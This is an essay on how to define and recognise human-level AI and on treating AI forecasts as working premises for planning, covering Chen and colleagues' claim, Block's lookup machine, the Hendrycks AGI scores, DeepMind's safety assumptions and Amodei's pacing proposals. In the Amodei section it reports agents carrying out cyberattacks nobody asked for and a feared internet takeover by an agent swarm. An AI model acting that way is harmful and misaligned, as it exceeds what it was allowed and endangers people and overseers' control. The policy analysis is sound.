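Someone who forecasts human-level AI by 2047 should be able to say what would show that the forecast had come true. People disagree about this so much that some think human-level AI has already arrived. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that today's language models have it. If they are right, its arrival can no longer be forecast. Some of their critics think that nobody can recognise a thinking machine just by watching what it does. If these critics are right and human-level AI has to think, nobody could tell from a machine's behaviour whether a dated forecast had come true.

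### The argument that it is already here

Chen and colleagues informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that people can recognise clear cases without one. For example, humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, even though it is far better at sums.

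Chen and colleagues want us to judge whether machines are intelligent in the same way we judge other people. We infer that a person is intelligent from what they say and do, without looking inside their head, and no single test is decisive. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain what we observe.

Their evidence comes in three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in the university's account of the commentary:

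- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues say that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and they don't require the third because hardly any human reaches it. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 would arguably belong in the third tier, at least in one field.

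For the first tier, Johnson mentions a 2025 experiment in which judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at once for five minutes, then had to choose which was the human. GPT-4.5 evidently won because it played the character it was instructed to play well, not because it was more human than a person. The experiment shows that a machine can hold a convincing short conversation, but the expert tier is much better evidence of intelligence.

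### Their answers to objections

Mindplex's *Turing’s Ghost in the Machine* (2026) counts ten objections that the commentary answers. Many of the answers are that people share the limitation and we still call them intelligent. For example, people have false memories, much as models confidently make things up. The commentary answers the objection that models have no bodies by pointing to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and to an alien known only by radio, which we would still credit with intelligence. It answers the objection that models don't set their own goals with the example of an oracle, which would still be intelligent if it gave accurate answers only when asked.

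These answers are fairly convincing about intelligence, but less so about "almost all cognitive tasks", the definition the argument began with. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, pointed out that some of the cognitive tasks people do involve controlling their movements, so the alien on the radio might be very intelligent and still not meet the definition. The oracle has a similar problem, because much of a manager's job is noticing what needs doing before anyone asks.

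Critics say that children learn a concept from a few examples, whereas language models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply, less convincingly, that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but learning is itself one of the cognitive tasks people do. An employee who needed ten years to learn each new procedure would not be as good as one who needed a week, even if both ended up performing equally well.

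The best-known objection is that models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding it and must therefore fail at anything new. In the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, one philosopher argued that models only interpolate, filling in between examples they have seen, and never extrapolate beyond them. Another commenter replied that the distinction is hard to apply. Text can vary in so many ways that almost any new passage lies outside the range of the examples. Models have also since solved problems that every mathematician who tried them had failed to solve. If they did this by interpolating, then interpolation is enough for much of what people had assumed needed something more.

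### Pears and wax pears

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, objected to the comparison with other people. He argued that an inference to the best explanation should use all the available evidence, which, when we judge a colleague, includes the fact that the colleague has a human brain. He compared this with judging fruit in a grocery, where a quick look is normally enough but wouldn't be if you knew that many people had been working hard to make imitations.

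Some numbers show how much this matters. Suppose half the pears in a shop are wax, every real pear looks right and so do nine in ten of the wax ones. The probability that a pear that looks right is real is then:

0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53%

In an ordinary shop, where perhaps one pear in ten thousand is wax, the same look leaves almost no doubt that a pear is real. The look has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, in both shops, so nearly all of our confidence in the ordinary shop comes from knowing what shops usually sell. Similarly, we are sure that a colleague is intelligent largely because we knew it before the colleague spoke. Chen and colleagues are right that we credit people with intelligence on much weaker evidence than models have given, but it doesn't follow that requiring more evidence from machines is unfair.

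A suspicious shopper can bite the pear. If only one in a thousand good-looking wax pears would pass that test, passing it has a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and raises the probability that the pear is real from 53% to 99.9%. So Maudlin's point is a reason to give machines harder tests, which could in principle make up for the doubt.

Recognising human-level AI by testing it requires the right tests. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that models had achieved the most important parts of general intelligence, but warned against trusting professional exams. A person who passes a medical exam can usually do many related things that the exam doesn't cover, whereas a model that passes may have trained narrowly on that type of question. The exam is a good test for people because related abilities tend to occur together in humans, but it may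 be a much poorer test for machines.

Maudlin doesn't think harder tests would be enough. In his view, calling something intelligent means that it does something "appropriately similar" to what we do, not just that it gives the same answers. He also says we don't understand how we do it. By his standard, then, nobody could confirm that a machine was intelligent without at least a partial theory of cognition, though he thinks what we know about how computers work already counts against their being intelligent.

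It is also unclear how closely a machine's methods must resemble a human's. Claude doesn't add by carrying the one, as most adults do, but it is still adding. Someone who thinks this difference disqualifies Claude needs to explain why, and would presumably not disqualify a person who added the same way Claude does.

The philosopher Edward Feser made a more basic complaint in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (Catholic World Report, 2026). He argues that we have to settle what it would be for machines to have intelligence before we ask whether they do. He thinks Chen and colleagues beg that question by assuming a behavioural notion, on which being intelligent is just acting intelligently. They do rely heavily on behaviour, and their clear cases don't help much, because people who agree that humans are intelligent and pocket calculators aren't can still disagree about a language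 model.

### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block published the classic counterexample to behavioural definitions of intelligence in 1981. He described a machine whose programmers have written a reply in advance to everything a judge could sensibly type at each point in a conversation of limited length. The machine looks up the conversation so far in a table and prints the stored reply. It would pass the Turing test, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent, because the intelligence behind its replies is the programmers'.

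This imaginary case is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as behaviour, even if nobody ever builds the machine. But Chen and colleagues can treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence rather than its definition, and then it matters whether a lookup table could really be producing the behaviour.

A language model couldn't sustain a long conversation by looking up stored replies, because the table would be too big. Suppose the judge makes twenty remarks of ten words each, with only ten sensible choices for each word. That gives 10^10 possible remarks at each turn and 10^200 possible sequences of twenty, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Even if each stored reply needed only one bit, a table of that size could cover all 10^10 opening remarks but not the 10^20 possible pairs of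 first and second remarks. A model that still makes sense after twenty turns must therefore compute its replies by some procedure that covers a huge number of cases at once.

Novelty also matters because an answer can be put in a table only if somebody already knows it. No one could have stored a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because no one had one until AI systems found it. When a model solves a problem that no person has solved, it cannot be repeating somebody else's answer. For the same reason, evaluators prefer new questions to published ones, which a model may have memorised.

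Maudlin says that the size of the table is irrelevant. Once we know that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, how large it must be is an open question, and he thinks language models prove that it need not be larger than the universe. But this proof assumes that language models are unintelligent, the point on which he and Chen and colleagues disagree. The table does show that good answers alone don't guarantee intelligence, but it gives no reason to think that a system small enough to build, and able to answer new questions, works anything like a table.

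Block's machine isn't a counterexample for forecasters who define human-level AI by what it can do. If somebody built one with entries for every kind of cognitive work as well as for conversation, it would count as human-level AI. Employers could use it to do anybody's job, and the people who had forecast its arrival would have been right, whether or not the machine was thinking.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

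A theorem by Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and their colleagues about learning from human behaviour doesn't establish what they wanted. They also call present AI systems "decoys". A wooden duck may fool real ducks, but studying one wouldn't show how ducks fly. The researchers worry that people who take the systems' likeness to humans seriously will end up with a poorer understanding of human thinking.

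The charge has two parts. The first, that developers can't make anything really like a human mind in the near future, depends on the theorem. The second, that matching people's outputs doesn't explain how people produce them, is true with or without it. Psychologists should take the second part seriously, since they might learn very little about human translators from a model that translates well. But the second part isn't evidence about how well the next model will translate.

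Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus connect the two questions in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to Chen and colleagues. They describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, whereas the models tended to answer confidently.

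This result is useful because the difference in method showed up as a difference in performance. Anybody can measure overconfidence by checking how often a model is right when it is sure, but someone who compared only the verdicts would have missed it. So even a forecaster with no interest in how machines think has a reason to look into their methods, since an odd method is a clue about where a machine is likely to fail.

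Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that success on benchmarks is not the flexible, reliable competence that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) used to mean, and that models are still brittle in unfamiliar situations. They play down AI's solutions to open mathematical problems, saying that these were mostly quick searches through existing techniques and that some of the problems were merely obscure. That was reasonable for the minor problems AI had solved by early 2026, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis is not obscure. Their claim about brittleness has held up better, and because it concerns performance, new tests can settle it.

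### Ten abilities and a score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to make the question measurable without waiting for a theory of how thinking works. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide these into ten abilities, give each a weight of 10%, and test them with tasks like those psychologists use on people. A score of 100% means AGI. Their results were:

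| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

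The most striking results are the zeros for storing memories. A typical question is "What topic did we discuss yesterday with her?" Developers partly make up for this weakness by giving models very long inputs, which can hold a whole set of documents or past conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they use a lot of computing power and fail on jobs that last days or weeks.

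Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, but they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. If storing memories counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part. Taken literally, that would mean scoring each model by its worst ability, and both models would get zero. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile of abilities, and point out that a model with a score of 90% and no lasting memory would still be badly impaired.

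The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is a poor basis for forecasting when a model will score 100%. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take about three and a half years, until early 2029. But ten of the 30 points came from adding sight and hearing, which can't be added again, and the memory score didn't change, so it has no trend to extend. Hendrycks and colleagues said only that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, and that prediction held.

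In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published thirteen months earlier, although OpenAI had by then moved on to GPT-6. The 57% is therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do at the end of 2026.

### Whether a map of human abilities fits machines

The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Researchers built it by giving many people many different tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together. For instance, people with large vocabularies tend to know more history. The researchers used a statistical method called factor analysis to group the tests, and treated each group as a sign of an underlying ability. One standard version has over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, 16 broad ones above them and general intelligence at the top. The 16 include touch and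 smell, but Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure minds rather than sensors.

They call the theory "the most empirically validated model of human cognition", which makes it sound more explanatory than it is. The theory describes how people's abilities vary together. It doesn't explain what the brain computes when someone follows an argument, by what procedure, or in which cells, so it isn't a theory of cognition at any of Marr's three levels. This is partly an advantage, because the tests could be built without understanding how thinking works.

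However, factor analysis can detect only abilities in which people differ. Nearly all healthy adults have two legs, so the number of legs explains almost none of the variation in how fast they run, even though they couldn't run without them. There may be mental abilities that everyone has to about the same degree and that psychologists therefore never needed to test, so a machine could score 100% and still lack one of them.

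*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also questions whether a test adapted from people measures the same property in a machine. If someone can repeat fifty digits after hearing them once, psychologists could reasonably expect that person to do well on other memory tests. But when a computer copies fifty digits from one file to another, this shows almost nothing about what else it can do. The evidence that these tests work comes from people, so it can't settle whether they work for machines.

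GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics but can't form lasting memories, which suggests that the human pattern doesn't carry over well. That combination would be extraordinary in a person, though not quite unknown. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, but two years later he scored 112 on an intelligence test, which is above average. He was plainly intelligent, yet he couldn't have held an ordinary job because he would have forgotten each day's work.

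A mix of very strong and very weak abilities that is rare in people may be normal in machines. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and they reject the idea that it advances towards human intelligence along a single line. If they are right, an overall percentage will never be very informative, but a list of separate abilities could still be. For example, a forecaster doesn't have to assume that memory and mathematics improve together to ask when a machine will be able to remember a month's work.

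### What each definition leaves to forecast

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggest asking whether a criticism is prescriptive or empirical. A prescriptive critic requires a system to work in a certain way as well as pass the test. An empirical critic predicts that the kind of system being criticised will fail at something, and is wrong if it doesn't. They think only empirical criticisms should count. That goes too far, because someone who wants to understand human thinking has good reason to care how a machine works. But the distinction sorts most of these disputes quite well.

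Whether models are overconfident, whether they can learn a job in a week and whether they cope with unfamiliar problems are questions about performance. Everyone agrees about what Block's machine would do, so whether it is intelligent is a question about what "intelligent" means. The dispute over bodies and goals involves both kinds of question, because people can test whether a model notices what needs doing, but they also have to decide whether a system that doesn't notice counts as intelligent.

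The blog post *Turing cycles* argues that Chen and colleagues switch between "general intelligence" and "AGI" as if they meant the same thing. "General intelligence" is already a problematic idea, because human intelligence is a set of interrelated abilities and not one thing. "AGI" also brings to mind superintelligence and the robots of science fiction. So a reader could accept that models have general intelligence in some sense and still be surprised to hear that AGI has arrived.

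The choice of definition decides how much of the future is left to predict:

| Standard | Met by late 2026? | Left to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth and depth like an individual person's (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, in their view | Only what comes after arrival |
| A well-educated adult's level in all ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not by GPT-5 | When the weakest abilities, especially memory, catch up |
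| Flexible, reliable competence in new situations, with goals of its own (Quattrociocchi and colleagues) | No, in their view | When systems stop failing in unfamiliar conditions |
| Human performance in virtually all domains (Shulman and Bostrom) | No, since models are still worse at work that calls for judgment | When the last important gaps close |
| Thinking in much the way people do (Maudlin) | No, in his view, but nobody can check fully | When science explains human thinking, and whether machines turn out to resemble it |

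Only Maudlin's standard requires a theory of cognition. A 2020 prediction that human-level AI would arrive by 2026 was right by Chen and colleagues' standard and wrong by Shulman and Bostrom's, and no discovery about the brain would change either judgement.

Forecasters who use a performance standard still have to say what they are testing. A commenter at Leiter Reports asked whether the "it" in "is it intelligent?" means GPT-5 or a single conversation with GPT-5, and concluded that there may be no single thing there to be intelligent. Forecasters can manage with a more practical answer, but they need one because a model alone, a model with a search engine, a hundred copies working together and a model with a mathematician to tell it where to look may all perform very differently. A forecast that doesn't say how much help is allowed could come true years earlier for one of these systems than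 for another.

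## Forecasts as working premises in planning

Few organisations can wait until everyone agrees on whether human-level AI is coming, or on what would count as its arrival. A company has to decide this year how much to spend on safety research, and a government has to decide what to put in its next bill. Both have to make assumptions about the future of AI. They can plan around an assumption without believing it, and doing so can be reasonable on much weaker evidence than belief would require.

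### Believing and accepting

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992) that when we decide what to do, we rely on what we believe and also on propositions that we merely accept in a context. He argued that practical pressures can make this reasonable.

Suppose the builder converting the couple's loft expects the job to cost between £40,000 and £55,000, and the couple think £47,000 is the most likely figure. When they decide how much to borrow, they assume the bill will be £55,000, because running out of money partway through the job would be much worse than borrowing slightly too much. They would still say £47,000 if a friend offered a prize for the closest guess, because they have accepted the higher figure only for deciding how much to borrow, without coming to believe it. Bratman uses a building project in much the same way.

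Bratman distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition and pretence. The couple might suppose over dinner that the bill came to £100,000, to see what they would do, but they wouldn't borrow that much. They do borrow £55,000, and they aren't trying to fool anyone about what they expect.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made a similar distinction in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true, while accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise. People can choose what they accept but not, at least directly, what they believe. A defence lawyer can accept throughout a trial that a client is innocent while privately doubting it.

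A working premise is a proposition that someone takes as given for a purpose such as planning, whether or not they fully believe it. A planner can prepare for human-level AI by 2035 while thinking there is only a 10% chance that it will arrive by then. Showing that arrival by 2035 is unlikely is therefore not enough to show that the plan is a mistake. However, the premise is reasonable only for its purpose. A couple might assume that their building work will cost £55,000 when planning their budget, but they would be foolish to rely on that figure when deciding whether the builder had overcharged them.

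Organisations use working premises because they can't weigh every possible future by its probability for every decision, as an ideal planner might. Hundreds of people have to make choices that fit together, which is much easier if they all assume the same thing.

### How AI research began

AI research began with a working premise. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing predicted that within about fifty years, computers with about a billion bits of storage would be good at imitating people. He expected that an average judge, after five minutes of questioning, would have no more than a 70% chance of telling which of two hidden players was the machine. GPT-4.5 comfortably met this standard in 2025.

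Turing admitted that he could not prove his forecasts, but he saw no point in hiding them. He thought scientists work from conjectures as well as established facts. "Conjectures are of great importance since they suggest useful lines of research," he wrote, and they would do no harm as long as people clearly distinguished them from proved facts.

Five years later, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed the Dartmouth conference, a two-month study by ten men. They planned to "proceed on the basis of the conjecture" that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They also forecast that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one major problem, such as getting machines to use language, in a single summer. The conjecture had no deadline, so a failed forecast would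 be only weak evidence against it.

Armstrong and colleagues write of the proposal that "rarely have such plausible predictions turned out to be so wrong". They judged it by what people knew in 1955 and concluded that it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available. Its organisers were as close to experts on AI as anyone could be. They divided the problem into parts, knew that a machine could not search through every possibility, and suggested simple models to start from.

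Some of the weaknesses were visible at the time. Philosophers had long pointed out how complicated the mind is. The IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected such a machine to think had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted. Turing had allowed for about 13,600 times as much storage. Armstrong and colleagues think the proposal would have been close to ideal if its organisers had expressed more uncertainty about which parts would be hard.

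A working premise can be fruitful and still send people in the wrong direction for decades. The conjecture did better as a premise than the forecast did as a prediction, because it led capable people to start work. But it also led them to try to describe an ability exactly and then program it. Allen and Greaves still assumed in 2011 that the understanding had to come first, but training produced the machines that now use language.

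### When preparation pays

Suppose that preparing for human-level AI costs 1 unit, that its arrival would cause a loss of 1,000 if nobody had prepared, and that preparation would remove 5% of this loss. Preparation then saves 50 if human-level AI arrives and nothing if it doesn't. For a planner whose credence in arrival is p, it pays on average when:

p × 50 > 1, or p > 2%

In general, the credence has to exceed the cost of preparing divided by the amount that preparing would save.

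A planner with a credence of 10% should therefore prepare, and does not need to claim 90% to justify doing so. Even Davidson's estimate of 2.6% for the next ten years, which ignores AI's achievements so far, is just high enough to warrant preparing. People who disagree about whether human-level AI will take twenty years or eighty may have no reason to disagree about whether to prepare.

They may have much more reason to disagree about whether preparation would remove 5% of the loss. If it removed only 0.5%, it would save 5 units and be worth its cost only if the chance of human-level AI arriving were above 20%. If it removed 0.05%, it would save half a unit and wouldn't be worth its cost even if human-level AI were certain to arrive. Nobody has good evidence about how well most preparations for human-level AI would work, so a critic of a plan may do better to question whether its measures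 would work than to dispute its forecast.

The threshold also depends heavily on what the premise is for. *Reasons* (2002), a conference paper on judging arguments, makes the general point that grounds strong enough to support a conclusion in one context may be too weak in another. Suppose a health ministry is thinking of closing its medical schools because AI will soon do the work of doctors. If closing them saves 1 unit when the ministry is right and costs 100 when it is wrong, because good medical schools take decades to rebuild, closing them pays only when:

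p × 1 > (1 − p) × 100, or p > 99%

A ministry could sensibly pay for protection against human-level AI while continuing to train doctors in case such AI doesn't arrive. These policies are consistent because planners can prepare for more than one future without having to believe in any one of them.

Preparing for human-level AI competes for money with preparing for other dangers. If one unit of spending would save an average of 2 units when used to prepare for human-level AI and 5 when used to prepare for pandemics, both are worth doing, but a ministry with only one unit to spend should prepare for pandemics. A measure against one danger can also increase another. For example, a country that slows its own AI developers may let a less careful country take the lead.

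The calculation becomes unreliable when the probability is tiny and the loss is enormous. If the loss were a billion units instead of a thousand, preparation would be worthwhile at any credence above 1 in 50 million, and people could justify almost any expense by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. Nobody can tell whether the probability of an unprecedented event is 1 in 50 million or 1 in 50 billion, and there might be an equally small chance that the preparation itself causes the disaster. Planning for human-level AI doesn't usually depend on such an argument, because many informed people put the chance that it will arrive within a few decades well above 2%.

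### When to wait for more evidence

Preparing now can be better than doing nothing and still be worse than waiting. Suppose preparing uses 1 unit of resources and yields 50 units of benefit if human-level AI arrives. With a credence of 3%, preparing now is worth 0.03 × 50 − 1, or 0.5 units. If the planner will learn next year whether human-level AI is coming and can still prepare then, waiting is worth 0.03 × (50 − 1), or 1.47 units, because the planner prepares only if it is coming. Waiting is better unless there is at least a 66% chance that the news will come too late.

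At a credence of 20%, preparing now is worth 9 units and waiting is worth at most 9.8, so waiting is better only if the planner is at least 92% sure of getting the news in time. People with different credences can therefore reasonably disagree about when to start preparing, even if they agree that preparation will probably be needed eventually.

Extra time is also valuable only if people can learn something from it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, used this to explain why he now wants to slow AI down, though he saw little sense in the idea in 2023. He thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to show the behaviour that worries people, so studying them to make later models safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are much more informative, and that an extra year or two could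 greatly reduce the risk.

### Google DeepMind's assumptions

Some planners have stated their premises in unusual detail. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind intends to prevent AI from doing severe harm to humanity. They plan for a system that matches or exceeds 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they list five assumptions about how it will come about:

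| Assumption | Main defence | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will keep using today's approach, based on learning and search with ever more computation | It has worked well, its inputs can plausibly keep growing until 2030, and no rival is close | Safety measures fit today's training methods |
| AI will not stop improving at human level | AI already beats people at some complex tasks, and they found no principled argument for a ceiling | AI helps people to supervise AI |
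| The timing is uncertain, and 2030 is plausible | Forecasts vary widely, and forecasting technology is difficult | Developers can put the measures in place at short notice |
| AI may speed up its own development | Some economic models allow runaway growth | Safety researchers will use AI too |
| Abilities will not jump far ahead without a matching jump in computation or research | Progress in AI has not been that sudden so far | Researchers test as they go and leave remoter dangers for later |

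The assumption about timing is a good example of a modest premise. Shah and colleagues believe only that powerful AI might arrive by 2030, and they plan to be ready in case it does. One of their supporting points is wrong because it repeats a mistaken finding about experts from Armstrong and Sotala, which Grace had corrected nine years earlier. The premise still holds because the forecasts do vary widely.

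Their assumption about AI speeding up its own development is also modest, because they need only the premise that rapid acceleration is plausible. They cite both the economist William Nordhaus, who thought economic growth of 20% a year was at least a century away, and researchers who gave even odds to explosive growth by 2100, and they don't have to decide who is right.

The assumption that there will be no large jumps is much more demanding. Shah and colleagues rely on it when they leave some dangers, such as those peculiar to superintelligence, for later research. If they are wrong about timing, they will have prepared too early, but if they are wrong about jumps, a danger they had set aside could arrive before anyone was ready. Suppose that postponing the work avoids 1 unit of loss, but that a sudden jump would then add 50. Postponing is worthwhile only if the chance of a jump is below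 2%, so it requires a credence above 98% that no jump will happen, whereas the original example required only a credence above 2% that something would. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a single leap from chatbots to machines that could replace all human workers would very likely bring some major problem they hadn't foreseen.

Measures against a severe danger are more likely to do harm when they are based on thin evidence, which is a good reason to postpone some of them. But waiting for clear evidence may mean waiting too long. This problem is called the evidence dilemma. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, could sometimes escape it. When they worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, they ruled this out by theoretical analysis. AI developers can't do the same for their next model, so they have to test it.

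Shah and colleagues handle the first assumption best, because they name two developments that would refute it. If today's approach stops making progress, much of their research will become less relevant, but so will the dangers it addresses. If a new approach replaces today's, they will have to fundamentally rethink many of their plans.

### Amodei's proposals on pacing

Amodei's case for slowing down has two main premises. One is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mostly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. The other comes from an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

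Neither premise requires human-level AI. A system that was excellent at AI research and hacking but couldn't run a school would be enough. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI that designs its own successors unaided as "not inevitable" but possible sooner than most institutions are ready for.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Amodei opposes a complete pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

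Amodei's last reason, that good choices can make the risks very small, matters most, and he says the least to support it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this but doesn't argue for it. As with the assumption about sudden jumps, being wrong about this premise would be very harmful, so it needs a high credence and not just a reasonable hope.

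Others doubt that the proposed measures suit the forecasts behind them. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Gould and Bostock (2026) tested 60-day and 14-day waits in a model of how AI might speed up its own development, described in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In the model, the 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only 126 days and the 14-day wait by 37, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which was only slightly worse.

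Amodei had spoken of gaining a year or two. If the delay kept growing in proportion, companies would have to wait nearly six months after each new model to gain even one year. This result comes from a single model of a process nobody has observed in full, so the exact figures don't deserve much trust, but the reason for the small effect is convincing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver should stop instead.

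These critics mostly accept Amodei's forecast, or a more alarming one. They dispute how much his measures would save, which was the 5% in the earlier example.

### The British government's statement

The British government has started to plan on a similar premise. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, that AI development might be approaching a point where it needs little or no human involvement. He based this on conversations with AI companies and the AI Security Institute, a government research body. The institute's directors told him in a letter published the same day that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

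Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers must report risks and incidents, that independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and that AI must serve the public good. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. None of this commits Britain to a date, and most of it would be easy to reverse.

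The domestic measures depend even less on the forecast, because better defences against current cyberattacks would be worth having even if AI never improved again. The government plans to make organisations that run essential services report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, and it has set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. An attack had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools.

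### Planning on the opposite premise

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from a very different premise in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to change the world as electricity did, profoundly but over decades. Factories gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and businesses to take similarly long to adapt to AI, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

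Narayanan and Kapoor's premise is mainly about how quickly people put AI to use. An AI proof of a famous theorem therefore does little to refute it, since AI can excel at mathematics long before hospitals trust it with patients. The rapid adoption of AI within AI companies is a bigger problem for the premise. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. An AI company doesn't have to persuade a hospital or a court before it uses its own models to build better ones, so the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect elsewhere might not slow AI development there.

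"AI as Normal Technology" recommends policies that build resilience, or society's ability to cope with unexpected harm, such as stronger cyber defences, better monitoring of how people use AI, and more research to reduce uncertainty. It opposes drastic measures aimed at superintelligence, such as restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because these could concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few systems.

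This advice is good but incomplete. A measure that is worth its cost under both premises can be justified without a forecast, and people who disagree about AI can adopt it together. The British cyber measures are examples, as are rules that make companies report incidents. But measures that help either way may not be enough. If AI starts to improve itself within a year or two, better cyber defences may remove only a small part of the danger, and a planner who gives that outcome a 10% chance would have to consider more expensive measures as well. To assess those, the planner needs to repeat the earlier calculation, counting only the loss that the cheaper measures wouldn't prevent.

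### Three ways a premise can mislead its users

Turing thought that conjectures would do no harm if people labelled them properly, but in practice people easily drop the label. In a small example from the British statement, Burnham says cautiously that it "looks like we could be approaching" a moment when AI needs little human involvement. The quotation released with it reads "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point", and no new evidence accounts for the loss of "could be". A speechwriter may only have preferred a stronger sentence, but people repeat strong sentences more than cautious ones.

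Premises can also harden into beliefs inside an organisation. People who spend years working out what follows from an assumption may stop noticing that it is one, and those who doubt it will probably apply for jobs elsewhere. This danger is no reason to plan without premises, since planners who assume that nothing will change are also relying on a premise, usually an unstated one. It is better to record people's credence in the premise separately and ask for it again from time to time. The couple can check what they really expect by asking what they would guess if the friend's prize were still on offer. Armstrong and colleagues recommend stating hidden assumptions for a related reason, because it shows where people disagree.

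Another complaint is that the people who choose the premise often gain from it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares based on a potential $30 trillion market.

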